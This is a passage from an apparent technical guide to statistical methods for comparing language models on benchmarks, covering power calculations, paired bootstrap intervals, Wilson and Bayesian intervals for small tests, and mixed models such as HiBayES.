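The shortcut is missing a factor of two because it counts the noise of only one model. If both models have an accuracy near p, each model's marks have variance p(1 − p), and the difference between their marks has variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). The shortcut starts from the formula for comparing one model with a fixed number, which contains p(1 − p) only once. Multiplying by 1 − r accounts for the pairing but does not add the second model's variance. An evaluator who stopped at 515 questions would have a power of about 51% and believe it was 80%.

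Kotawala attributes the halved figure to a formula in Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook, the program G\*Power, and the R package pwr. He appears to be wrong about pwr. Output in UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests* shows that its two-sample function already counts both models' noise. In Kotawala's example it would return 1,471 questions, and multiplying by 0.7 gives a nearly correct 1,030. The error is therefore easy to make with a one-sample formula but less widespread in software than Kotawala suggests. He does not claim that any published comparison contains it.

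### The resolution ratio

Kotawala also proposes a resolution ratio, q, for judging leads that developers have already published. It is the actual number of questions divided by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one with 80% power. He calls a difference unresolved if q is below 1, which he found for 11 of 40 pairs on one leaderboard and 4 of 9 on another.

His main example is the 0.46-point gap between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, where the original and exact McNemar tests gave p-values on either side of the 0.05 threshold. Of the 10,042 questions, gemma alone answered 295 correctly and Llama alone answered 249 correctly. The variance of the paired difference is 0.054, and the formula gives 20,255 as the required number of questions, so q is about 0.50. The result is correspondingly fragile. If one of gemma's 295 wins had gone to Llama, the original test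 would have given p = 0.06 instead of 0.049.

*The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) makes a well-known objection to calculations of this kind. When researchers put the observed difference into a power formula after the experiment, the p-value alone determines the result. A p-value of 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%, and A's lead over B, with p = 0.017, gives 67%. The p-value also determines q, which is the square of the lead in standard errors, divided by 7.85. A lead that is just significant has a q of 0.49, and q reaches 1 only when p falls to 0.005.

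Calculating power from the observed difference can also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that a nonsignificant result with high power means the true difference is close to zero. Among nonsignificant results, higher observed power goes with smaller p-values, which are stronger evidence of a difference. A smallest detectable gap calculated after the test is no more reliable as an upper limit on the true gap. Hoenig and Heisey give an example that amounts to a 2-point lead with a standard error of 1.03, which is just short of significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so it includes a true gap of 4 points even though the test had 97% power to detect one that large.

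Kotawala concedes that for a single pair of models, q contains no information beyond the p-value. He uses it instead to estimate how large a benchmark would have to be to detect gaps of this size reliably. A q below 1 does not mean that the models are equal or overturn a significant result. He adds that the ratio q is easier to adjust than a p-value when questions are clustered or a leaderboard compares many models.

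This reply answers the objection as far as interpretation goes, but q still depends on the observed gap, which is very noisy when models are close. On Winogrande, another test of everyday reasoning, two models split 241 discordant questions 121 to 120. The formula gives 2.4 million as the number of questions needed to detect this lead, which a single question could have reversed. A more useful target is a gap that the evaluator chose in advance because it would affect a decision. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) objects to treating planned power calculations as always sound and later ones as always suspect, and a planned calculation can start from a bad guess.

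Once the results have been collected, Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals, which can also support a claim that two models are practically equal. The evaluator first chooses the largest gap that would be negligible, then checks whether the 90% interval lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. For the HellaSwag pair, the 90% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.84 points. An evaluator who had set the margin at 1 point could conclude that the models are practically equal on questions of this kind, whichever version of McNemar's test is used.

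### Underpowered comparisons in language research

Card and colleagues showed in 2020 that language researchers had been running comparisons too small for the improvements they reported. They examined GLUE, then a leading collection of language-understanding tests, and estimated how often a new model would agree with the best existing one. From this they calculated the smallest detectable gap on each test and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed a state-of-the-art result:

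| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable gap | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI (pronouns) | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1,725 | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 1,821 | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI (finding answers in text) | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 390,965 | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

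One study estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons it collected had at least 80% power. Most of the papers that made these comparisons did not report a significance test on the test set.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. Card and colleagues imagine two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A survey of 25 people has a power of about 30%. To reach significance, at least 18 of the 25 must prefer the better system, so every significant survey in its favour shows a preference of 72% or more. If researchers publish only their significant results, the literature will overstate the difference.

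For designs without a simple formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher generates artificial results with a known gap between the models, runs the planned test on them, repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the test detects the gap. They found this way that a typical machine translation test of 2,000 sentences had about a 75% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

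Benchmarks that use a language model as the judge also can't reliably detect many of the improvements reported on them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) puts the smallest differences these benchmarks can reliably detect at 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the median of 60 published improvements was 0.28. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, were too small for that benchmark to detect reliably. Adding judges can help more than adding questions. On MT-Bench, two judges grading 30 questions were as reliable as one judge grading 77.

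### Coupled generation

A comparison can also need less data if the models share the same random numbers, as in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), then uses random numbers to pick one. Sharing these numbers doesn't change each model's probability of giving any particular answer, so the expected gap between the models stays the same. But models with similar probabilities will tend to pick the same tokens, and therefore to be right or wrong together.

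Suppose model A has a 70% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly and model B has a 60% chance. If they sample their answers with separate random numbers, exactly one of them is right 46% of the time. With shared random numbers, A is right whenever B is, so exactly one is right only 10% of the time. A's expected lead is 10 points either way, but sharing reduces the variance of the difference on this question from 0.45 to 0.09.

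The savings depend on how similar the models are. On MMLU's college computer science questions, comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters took 40% fewer samples for the same precision. The saving reached 75% for the most similar pairs and was close to zero for very different models. The method therefore suits developers who compare successive or compressed versions of one model. It can't reduce question noise, and it requires control over the sampling and, in its basic form, a shared vocabulary of tokens, conditions that outside evaluators of closed models can rarely meet. The models answered the multiple-choice tests with a single letter. The benefit may be smaller for models that reason at length, since their texts have more chances to diverge.

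*Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces the idea to "common random numbers", an older technique for comparing simulated systems. With language models, reusing one seed (the number that starts the random sequence) for every question links the answers to different questions. In a test of Qwen2.5-7B, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that a shared seed pushed all the answers in a run towards the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D then varied between runs about 12 times as much as they would have by chance. The number of correct answers did not become more variable, because gains and losses cancelled out, but this may not happen on other benchmarks. Using a separate seed for each question, shared by both models, avoids the problem.

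## Bootstrap intervals

The formulas for standard errors and power apply to average marks. Many comparisons use other quantities, such as a ratio of error rates, a median cost, or an F1 score (which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds). The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, gives an interval for almost any of them. Vrdoljak and colleagues used it to calculate an interval for Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra.

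An evaluator usually cannot draw fresh questions from the wider population. The bootstrap instead repeatedly draws questions from the benchmark and uses the spread of the results to estimate the spread that fresh questions would cause.

### The paired bootstrap

1. Put both models' marks side by side, so that each of the n questions is one row.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement. Some questions will appear several times, and about 37% will not appear at all.
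3. Recompute the gap between the models on the drawn rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 gaps. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

Drawing whole rows keeps the comparison paired. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) does this by using the same sampled identifiers for both systems in every round. If an evaluator drew separate questions for each model, the interval for A's 2-point lead would run from about −2.1 to 6.1 points instead of 0.4 to 3.6.

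In the permutation test example, A's score minus B's on the five tasks was 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, an average of 0.18. One resample might contain the third task twice, the second not at all, and the others once each. Its total is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8, so its average is 0.16. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible resamples, few enough to count them all. The average is zero or less in 51 of them, and the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.32.

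The bootstrap interval excludes zero, although the permutation test gave p = 0.19 on the same data. The standard interval for a small sample, based on the t distribution, runs from −0.06 to 0.42. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because there are only five tasks.

On the benchmark of 1,000 questions, the bootstrap interval for A's lead matches the one from the paired formula. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple interval formula, such as the relative reduction in errors. A makes 300 errors and B makes 320, so A makes about 6% fewer, with a bootstrap interval of roughly 1% to 11%.

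Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use and more when a result is borderline. About 15,000 are needed for a 95% chance that a tail meant to hold 2.5% of the resamples holds between 2.25% and 2.75%. Extra resamples only make the percentiles more precise. As *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) points out, they do not add data, so an interval from 45 questions stays wide however many the evaluator draws.

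### Percentile, studentized and bias-corrected intervals

The interval in step 5 is the percentile interval. Rescaling the statistic does not change the conclusion, so an evaluator who bootstraps a ratio and one who bootstraps its logarithm get equivalent intervals. The percentile interval is usually adequate for a difference in accuracy over several hundred questions or more.

The studentized interval, or bootstrap t, is better for skewed measurements, such as costs or completion times where a few tasks take far longer than the rest. In such data the average and its standard error tend to be too small together, when a sample happens to miss the long tail. Each resample therefore gets its own standard error, and the evaluator records

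t\* = (resampled gap − observed gap) / resampled standard error

The lower end of the studentized interval is the observed gap minus the 97.5th percentile of t\* times the original standard error. The upper end uses the 2.5th percentile instead. In Hesterberg's example of 1,664 telephone repair times, the percentile interval reached 0.68 below the mean and 0.72 above it. The studentized interval reached 0.65 below and 0.76 above, so the percentile method made only about a third of the studentized method's correction for skewness. The studentized method needs a standard error for every resample, which may require a second bootstrap inside the first. It also works poorly for some statistics, including correlations.

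Efron's bias-corrected and accelerated interval, known as BCa, keeps the resampled gaps but reads off different percentiles:

adjusted percentile = Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

Here Φ converts a normal value into a percentile, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The bias term z₀ is the normal value that matches the share of resamples below the observed result, and the term *a* measures how the standard error changes with the true value. If exactly half the resamples fall below the observed result and *a* is zero, BCa gives the percentile interval. If 55% fall below it and *a* is zero, the interval moves up to the 4.4th and 98.6th percentiles, because resampling tends to lower the statistic. The correction matters for statistics that are not plain averages, but it does not fix the narrowness of intervals from very small samples.

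Some software also offers a reverse percentile interval, which reflects the ordinary percentile interval around the observed result. Hesterberg advises against it because, with skewed data, it extends too far in the wrong direction.

### Choosing what to resample

The interval covers only the variation that the resampling imitates:

| What the evaluator redraws | What the interval covers |
|---|---|
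| Questions, each with all its answers | New questions of the same kind |
| Answers only, with the questions fixed | Another run on the same questions |
| Whole clusters, such as passages | New passages with their questions |
| Whole languages or benchmarks | Other languages or benchmarks |

Resampling questions captures the randomness in models' answers as well as in the choice of questions, even if each model answered each question only once, because every score already includes the luck of that answer. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) ran each system once and describes its intervals as covering variation across questions rather than across runs. This understates their coverage, because they leave out only influences that shift many answers in a run together, such as a change in the software.

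When a model has answered each question several times, the bootstrap should draw whole questions and keep each question's answers together, as *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) does. Also redrawing the answers within each drawn question would count answer noise twice. For A and B, with five answers per question, this would raise the standard error of the lead from 0.46 to about 0.56 points.

For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator keeps every question and resamples only the answers within each one. This underestimates the answer variance when there are few answers per question. The estimate averages half the true variance with two answers per question and is zero with one. Multiplying the standard error by √(K/(K − 1)), where K is the number of answers per question, corrects this when K is at least two.

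When comparisons come in clusters, the bootstrap has to resample whole clusters. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared four models' research proposals in 200 contexts, with six pairwise comparisons per context. Resampling whole contexts instead of the 1,200 individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The models were far enough apart that their ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples with either method.

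The choice of what to resample matters more when a claim extends to other languages. In Sälevä and colleagues' tests of multilingual question answering, gemma2-9B's scores had a standard deviation of 5.05 points between languages, against 1.21 from questions and answers within a language, so differences between languages accounted for about 95% of the variance. This variation can remain when two models are compared. Clarus-7B beat gemma2-9B by 8.8 points in English and lost to it by 9.0 in German, each with an uncertainty of less than 2 points. Resampling only questions would give a narrow interval for the average over these languages, but it would show little about the result in a language outside the set.

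Whichever unit is resampled, a bootstrap interval does not account for conditions that stay the same throughout the data. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that its own intervals do not show how the results would change with other datasets, models or families of prompts.

### Composite scores

Many leaderboards rank models by the plain average of several benchmark scores. With G benchmarks and independent questions, the variance of that average is

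( Var₁/n₁ + Var₂/n₂ + … + Var_G/n_G ) / G²

where Var_b is the variance of a mark on benchmark b and n_b is its number of questions. Each benchmark has the same weight in the score, but a benchmark with a tenth of the questions contributes ten times the variance.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, tested five fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. They averaged each version's scores on GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems) and MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects). GSM8K had 8.6% of the questions but supplied about 91% of the variance in the average. The difference in size explains nearly all of this, because GSM8K's share would be 14,042 / 15,361, or 91.4%, if marks on individual questions had equal variance on both benchmarks.

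A small benchmark can even make a comparison less precise than it was without it. Suppose an evaluator averages A's lead on the benchmark of 1,000 questions with its lead on a new one of 100 questions, where the paired differences have the same variance. The standard errors are 0.83 and 2.64 points, and the standard error of the average is

½ × √(0.83² + 2.64²) = 1.38 points

Doubling the small benchmark would lower this to 1.02 points, whereas doubling the large one would add ten times as many questions and lower it only to 1.35.

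To bootstrap a composite score, the evaluator resamples questions within each benchmark separately, keeping each benchmark at its original size, and averages the resulting benchmark scores. Pooling all the questions first would instead estimate a score in which MMLU has more than ten times GSM8K's weight.

The 91% figure also depends on the unit of resampling. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects in MMLU, its share of the variance rose from 9.0% to 86.7%, because it has only 57 subjects. The effect on a comparison can be much smaller, because variation common to both models cancels out. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the average of six benchmarks, resampling subjects raised the standard error of the top model's lead only from 0.40 to 0.41 points.

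Resampling whole benchmarks tests how much a ranking depends on the choice of benchmarks. In *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026), the order of two models, TGTree and Pause-2, depended heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. TGTree came first in 52% of resamples and Pause-2 in 42%, but when BoolQ was excluded, TGTree came first in 27% and Pause-2 in 67%.

### Small samples and scores near the limits

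Evaluators sometimes turn to the bootstrap because they have too little data for the usual formulas. Hesterberg calls this backward. The percentile interval is narrower than the t interval in small samples, for two reasons: it divides by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance, and it makes no allowance for the uncertainty in that estimate. His figures imply the following for averages of normally distributed marks:

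| Questions | Width compared with the t interval | Actual coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 82% | 90.4% |
| 20 | 91% | 92.8% |
| 40 | 96% | 94.0% |
| 80 | 98% | 94.4% |

Using more extreme percentiles widens the interval to correct for its being too narrow. With five tasks, the adjusted interval runs from roughly the 0.1th to the 99.9th percentile. In the worked example this gives −0.06 to 0.38, which includes zero, unlike the unadjusted interval.

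Right-or-wrong marks are not normally distributed. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions with known true accuracies. Percentile bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than they should have for single scores, clustered questions, paired comparisons and F1 scores, even with 10,000 resamples. They recommend Bayesian intervals for most such cases.

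The bootstrap fails when a score is 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval has no width and implies certainty. A similar problem arises in a comparison when one model wins every question on which the two differ. Suppose two models agree on 96 of 100 questions and A wins the other four. A resample shows no lead only if it misses all four, which happens with probability 0.96¹⁰⁰, or 1.7%, so the 95% interval excludes zero. But if the models were equally good, one of them would still win all four one time in eight, and the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.06.

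### Ranks of tied models

An evaluator can also rank all the models in each resample and report the middle 95% of each model's ranks. These intervals cover the true ranks too rarely when several models are equally good. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) simulated leaderboards of 10 and 30 models, with intended coverage between 90% and 98%. Average coverage was 98.4% without ties but only 66.1% with them. The standard is strict because a tied model's interval must contain every rank it shares. If ten models tie for first place, each of their intervals must contain all ranks from 1 to 10.

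In the simulations with 30 models, ties and a 95% target, coverage was about 0.57 with both 10 and 200 observations per model, so more data did not help. If ten models are exactly equal, their observed scores still differ by chance. Each resample starts from those scores and adds noise of about the same size as the chance differences, so the model that happened to come first stays near the top in most resamples. A larger benchmark shrinks the chance differences and the resampling noise in the same proportion, so the models are no more likely to change places.

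*Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) notes that the bootstrap works with only two tied models. Their order reverses in more than 2.5% of resamples unless the observed gap is at least about 1.96 standard errors, and a gap that large occurs by chance only 5% of the time.

One remedy is to draw fewer questions than the benchmark contains, which adds noise without changing the observed gaps. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) applied this to a ranking of schools, drawing about 35% as many observations as each school had. The intervals became 58% longer on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapping ranks at all, since institutions in such rankings tend to differ little. Neighbouring models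 on many AI leaderboards also differ little. Bootstrapping the gaps between models avoids the problem, because intervals that hold for all the gaps at once yield valid rank intervals, however many models tie.

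## Small and nested tests: Bayesian and mixed models

Like the bootstrap, the ordinary 95% interval is unreliable on small tests. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent marks is roughly normally distributed, and a small test has too few marks for this approximation to hold.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this interval in the same simulations as the bootstrap. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 tests of each size at each accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Under the same assumptions, coverage would be about 77% with 10 questions and 50% with 3.

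Those figures are averages over all accuracies, and the normal interval does worst near 0% and 100%. For a model whose true accuracy is 95%, coverage is as follows (the Wilson interval is an alternative explained below):

| Questions | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 92% |
| 100 | 88% | 97% |

Most of the misses with 20 questions come from perfect scores. A model with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of answering all 20 correctly, and the formula then gives a standard error of zero.

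### Nineteen right out of twenty

Suppose model A answers 19 of 20 questions correctly. The normal interval is

0.95 ± 1.96 × √( 0.95 × 0.05 / 20 )

or 85.4% to 104.6%, which includes impossible accuracies. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, avoids this. It contains every true accuracy θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that θ itself would produce. Solving for θ gives

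( s + z²/2n ± z × √( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where s is the score, n the number of questions and z is 1.96. For 19 out of 20, the interval runs from 76.4% to 99.1%. Its centre is 87.7%, well below the score. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the shift as the effect of adding about four imaginary answers to the data, half of them right and half wrong.

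A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the accuracy before the test, and updates it with the results to get a posterior. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, S right answers out of N give the posterior Beta(1 + S, 1 + N − S), a standard distribution for proportions. For A this is Beta(20, 2), and its middle 95%, called a credible interval, runs from 76.2% to 98.8%. Given the prior, A's accuracy has a 95% probability of lying in this interval. Many readers wrongly interpret confidence intervals the same way.

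| Method | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Beta interval. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. With 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%, the Wilson interval contains the true accuracy only 90% of the time. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for AI agents that attempt a task only a few times. For three successes in three attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 44% to 100%, whereas the normal interval has zero width.

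### The probability that A beats B

Suppose model B gets 16 of 20 right, so its posterior is Beta(17, 5). To find the probability that A is better, the evaluator draws one accuracy from each posterior, repeats this several thousand times, and counts how often A's is higher. Here the probability is 91%. The same draws give an interval for A's lead or for the ratio of error rates.

The answer also depends on the prior. The two parameters of a Beta prior act like right and wrong answers from an earlier test, so a Beta(18, 2) prior has the weight of 20 questions with 90% correct. If the evaluator uses the same prior for both models, the results are:

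| Prior | Probability that A is better | Expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), uniform | 91% | 13.6 points |
| Beta(18, 2) | 87% | 7.5 points |
| Beta(90, 10) | 74% | 2.5 points |

The observed lead is 15 points in every row. The stronger the prior belief that both models score about 90%, the more of that lead the calculation attributes to luck.

Evaluators disagree about which prior to use. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the uniform one, so that the benchmark results alone determine the interval. When they simulated models whose accuracies clustered around 83%, the uniform prior made the intervals too wide, but the problem shrank quickly with more data. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), who present the UK AI Security Institute's statistical framework *HiBayES*, argue that evaluators usually know something about a model's likely score, and that treating every score as equally likely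 is often unreasonable. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026) compromises by centring the prior on a mean m from public results but giving it the weight of only two questions. With s right answers out of n, the estimate is then (2m + s)/(2 + n). If m is 90%, A's estimated accuracy is 94.5%, compared with 90.9% under the uniform prior.

Drawing from two separate posteriors does not account for both models answering the same questions. For right-or-wrong answers, we can instead estimate the share of all discordant questions (those only one model gets right) that favour A. A is better than B if this share is more than half. With a uniform prior on the share, the posterior is Beta(1 + b, 1 + c), where b and c are the numbers of questions that only A and only B got right. On the benchmark of 1,000 questions, where b is 45 and c is 25, the probability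 that A is better is 99.1%, compared with 83% from two separate posteriors.

Bowyer and colleagues use a more elaborate paired method that also estimates the correlation between the models and gives an interval for the size of the lead. Arawjo found that the method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. The cause is probably computational. The method draws 10,000 combinations of accuracies and correlation from the prior and weights each by its fit to the data, and fewer combinations fit as the data grow.

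The 99.1% is almost exactly 1 minus half of McNemar's p-value of 0.017. The match depends on the uniform prior, which gives no special weight to the possibility that the models are equal. A developer who knows that most changes to a model do nothing should put most of the prior on a gap of zero, and would then be far less confident.

### A mixed model for benchmark results

Small tests are often nested, with several questions about each passage or several tasks in each codebase. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of such data with few questions, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate produced intervals with correct coverage. Ordinary and clustered standard errors did not. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian alternative, but Anglin has since obtained accurate intervals for single scores by adjusting both the effective number of observations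 and the degrees of freedom.

Mixed models handle nesting for any number of AI models at once. For right-or-wrong answers the usual form is a logistic regression:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = μ + α_m + u_c + δ_i

Here p is the probability that model m correctly answers question i in cluster c, and the left side is the logarithm of the odds. The constant μ sets the general level, and α_m is the effect of model m, which the evaluator wants to compare across models. The cluster effect u_c and the question effect δ_i are random effects, which are assumed to be drawn from normal distributions with mean zero and variances τ² and σ², respectively. An advantage of 0.5 in log-odds raises the chance of success from 50% to 62% on one question and from 90% to 94% on an easier one.

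The variance τ² measures how much clusters differ in difficulty, and σ² measures how much questions differ within a cluster. Random variation in a single answer has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, on the log-odds scale, so the share of variance between clusters is τ²/(τ² + σ² + 3.29). *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a regression of this kind, with one random effect per paper, to compare AI and human reviews of scientific papers. Differences between papers accounted for 25% to 29% of the variance. A share of 25% implies a standard deviation of 1.05 between papers, so a criticism with a 50% chance of being correct on an average paper would have a 74% chance on a paper one standard deviation more favourable.

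Whether an effect should be fixed or random depends on the claim being made. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compared language models on a list of yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, with fixed effects for the questions and a random effect for each paper. That choice suits a claim about how the models would answer the same questions about other papers. The comparison found no evidence that four of the models differed from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

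Results in log-odds need converting back into accuracies, and the accuracy on a question of average difficulty is not the overall accuracy. A model with an 88% chance of answering such a question correctly scores about 78% overall if question effects have a standard deviation of 2, because hard questions lower its accuracy more than easy ones raise it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which tested whether language models help novices with biology questions, therefore averaged the probabilities over simulated random effects.

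### Mixed models against plain averages

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models' answers to three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). They compared mixed models with plain averages and with averages that make proper use of repeated answers. In the simulations, the mixed models estimated generalized accuracy correctly and with less uncertainty.

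NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the work, says that all three methods gave similar estimates of each model's generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond. The plain average had the widest intervals and the mixed model the narrowest. The mixed model is probably more precise because it uses all 22 models' answers to estimate how the questions vary, but this precision depends on its assumptions about that variation. NIST claims the gain only for statistical models that are "well specified". The plain average needs fewer assumptions, and its wider intervals for generalized accuracy are valid.

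The variance components can also guide the design of a test. The models averaged roughly 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table questions, their scores varied less between attempts at the same question but more from one question to another. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would gain more from adding new questions about tables and from collecting repeated answers to the questions about fallacies. Mixed models also estimate each question's difficulty, which is the main focus of item response theory.

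### Partial pooling with HiBayES

Luettgau and colleagues combine mixed models with priors and intend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. It copes with so few by partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the average of all groups:

estimate = w × group's score + (1 − w) × overall average

The weight w is the variance of true scores between groups, divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error of the group's score. Suppose a model averages 70% over many subjects with 15 questions each. A single subject's score then has a standard error of about 12 points. If true accuracies differ between subjects with a standard deviation of 8 points, w is 0.31, and a subject with 14 of 15 right gets an estimate of 77% instead of 93%. HiBayES does this pooling in log-odds and estimates the between-group variance at the same time. Pooling makes it less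 likely that a lucky score on one subject will be mistaken for a real strength.

The framework's published demonstrations used much larger datasets. One covers Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimates of 47% and 84%. Another compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and finds GPT-4o ahead on two, DS-1000 (data science code) and BoolQ. Ordinary t-tests give the same result. With thousands of answers, pooling hardly changes the conclusions.

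With 20 questions, the priors would matter a great deal. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2 points of accuracy. The actual gap was 37 points, and the data from 8,025 answers easily outweighed the prior. A rough calculation suggests that with similar scores on only 20 questions per domain, the same prior would shrink the estimated gap to about 2 points. HiBayES also uses a scale of 0.1 for differences between the two AI models, so on a small test it could hide a real lead as easily as a false one.

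Luettgau and colleagues also propose comparing two models by the overlap of their credible intervals, and call the models equivalent if the narrower interval lies inside the wider one. This rule can call models equivalent when there is too little data to tell. For example, a model with 700 right out of 1,000 has an interval of about 67% to 73%, and one with 5 right out of 10 has an interval of 23% to 77%. The rule would call them equivalent, although the second could easily have an accuracy of 40%. Using the posterior distribution of the difference in accuracy avoids this problem.

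Their third demonstration is a stronger argument for modelling the data. It covers 11,650 attempts by four models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task and setting. Agents tended to pass a task every time or fail it every time, which an ordinary binomial regression did not capture well. A beta-binomial regression, which allows more variation in success rates, predicted the data better. By its estimates, more reasoning effort helped o3-mini at every level of difficulty, but helped o1 only on easy and medium tasks.

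### Six models on MMLU-Pro

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six open models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects. The models scored between 23.8% and 29.1%. The paper fitted a linear mixed model directly to the right-or-wrong marks, with random effects for subjects and for questions within subjects. The estimated variance was 0.0106 between subjects and 0.0572 between questions, with a residual variance of 0.1265.

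The question effect cancels out of a comparison, so only the remainder contributes to the uncertainty of a lead:

standard error = √( 2 × 0.1265 / 1,497 ) = 1.30 points

This is close to the typical paired standard error of 1.28. Mandujano Reyes's first model included an effect for subjects but not for questions. Its remainder was higher, at 0.1834, and so was its standard error, at 1.57 points, about what an unpaired test would give. A mixed model therefore accounts for pairing only if it has an effect for each question.

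Five of the 15 pairs had p-values below 0.05. After correction for 15 tests, three remained significant with paired tests and two with the mixed model. The results differed for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B, which had a p-value of 0.0034 in the mixed model, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033.

The mixed model uses one standard error for all pairs, but the paired standard errors ranged from 1.13 points for Yi-6B and its chat version to 1.40 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. The mixed model therefore understates the evidence when two models are closely related and overstates it when they are dissimilar.

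A more serious limit is that the mixed model assumes, in effect, that A's advantage over B is the same in every subject. Mandujano Reyes presents the model as a generalization of Miller's clustered standard errors, but its subject effect is shared by all models, so it cancels out when two models are compared, just as the question effect does. Where advantages differ between subjects, as Kotawala found for some MMLU-Pro leaders, a claim about new subjects needs another random effect for each combination of model and subject. The logistic regression above needs the same addition.

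### Checking the fit

A Bayesian mixed model usually has no exact solution, so software draws samples from the posterior in several random sequences, called chains. Luettgau and colleagues check that the chains agree (a statistic called R-hat should be close to 1), that the software reports almost no numerical failures, and that the samples carry enough independent information. Passing these checks means that the computation worked, but the model may still be wrong for the data.

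Evaluators can use simulation to check the priors before the test and the fitted statistical model after it. Before the test, the evaluator generates scores from the priors alone and checks whether they look plausible. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in log-odds, which HiBayES uses for the overall level, puts 95% of its probability between accuracies of 12% and 88%, so it would be a poor choice for a benchmark on which leading models score 97%. After the test, the evaluator simulates results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. If the real agents passed all ten attempts or failed all ten on most tasks, and the simulated agents rarely do, the statistical model leaves out something that affects its intervals.

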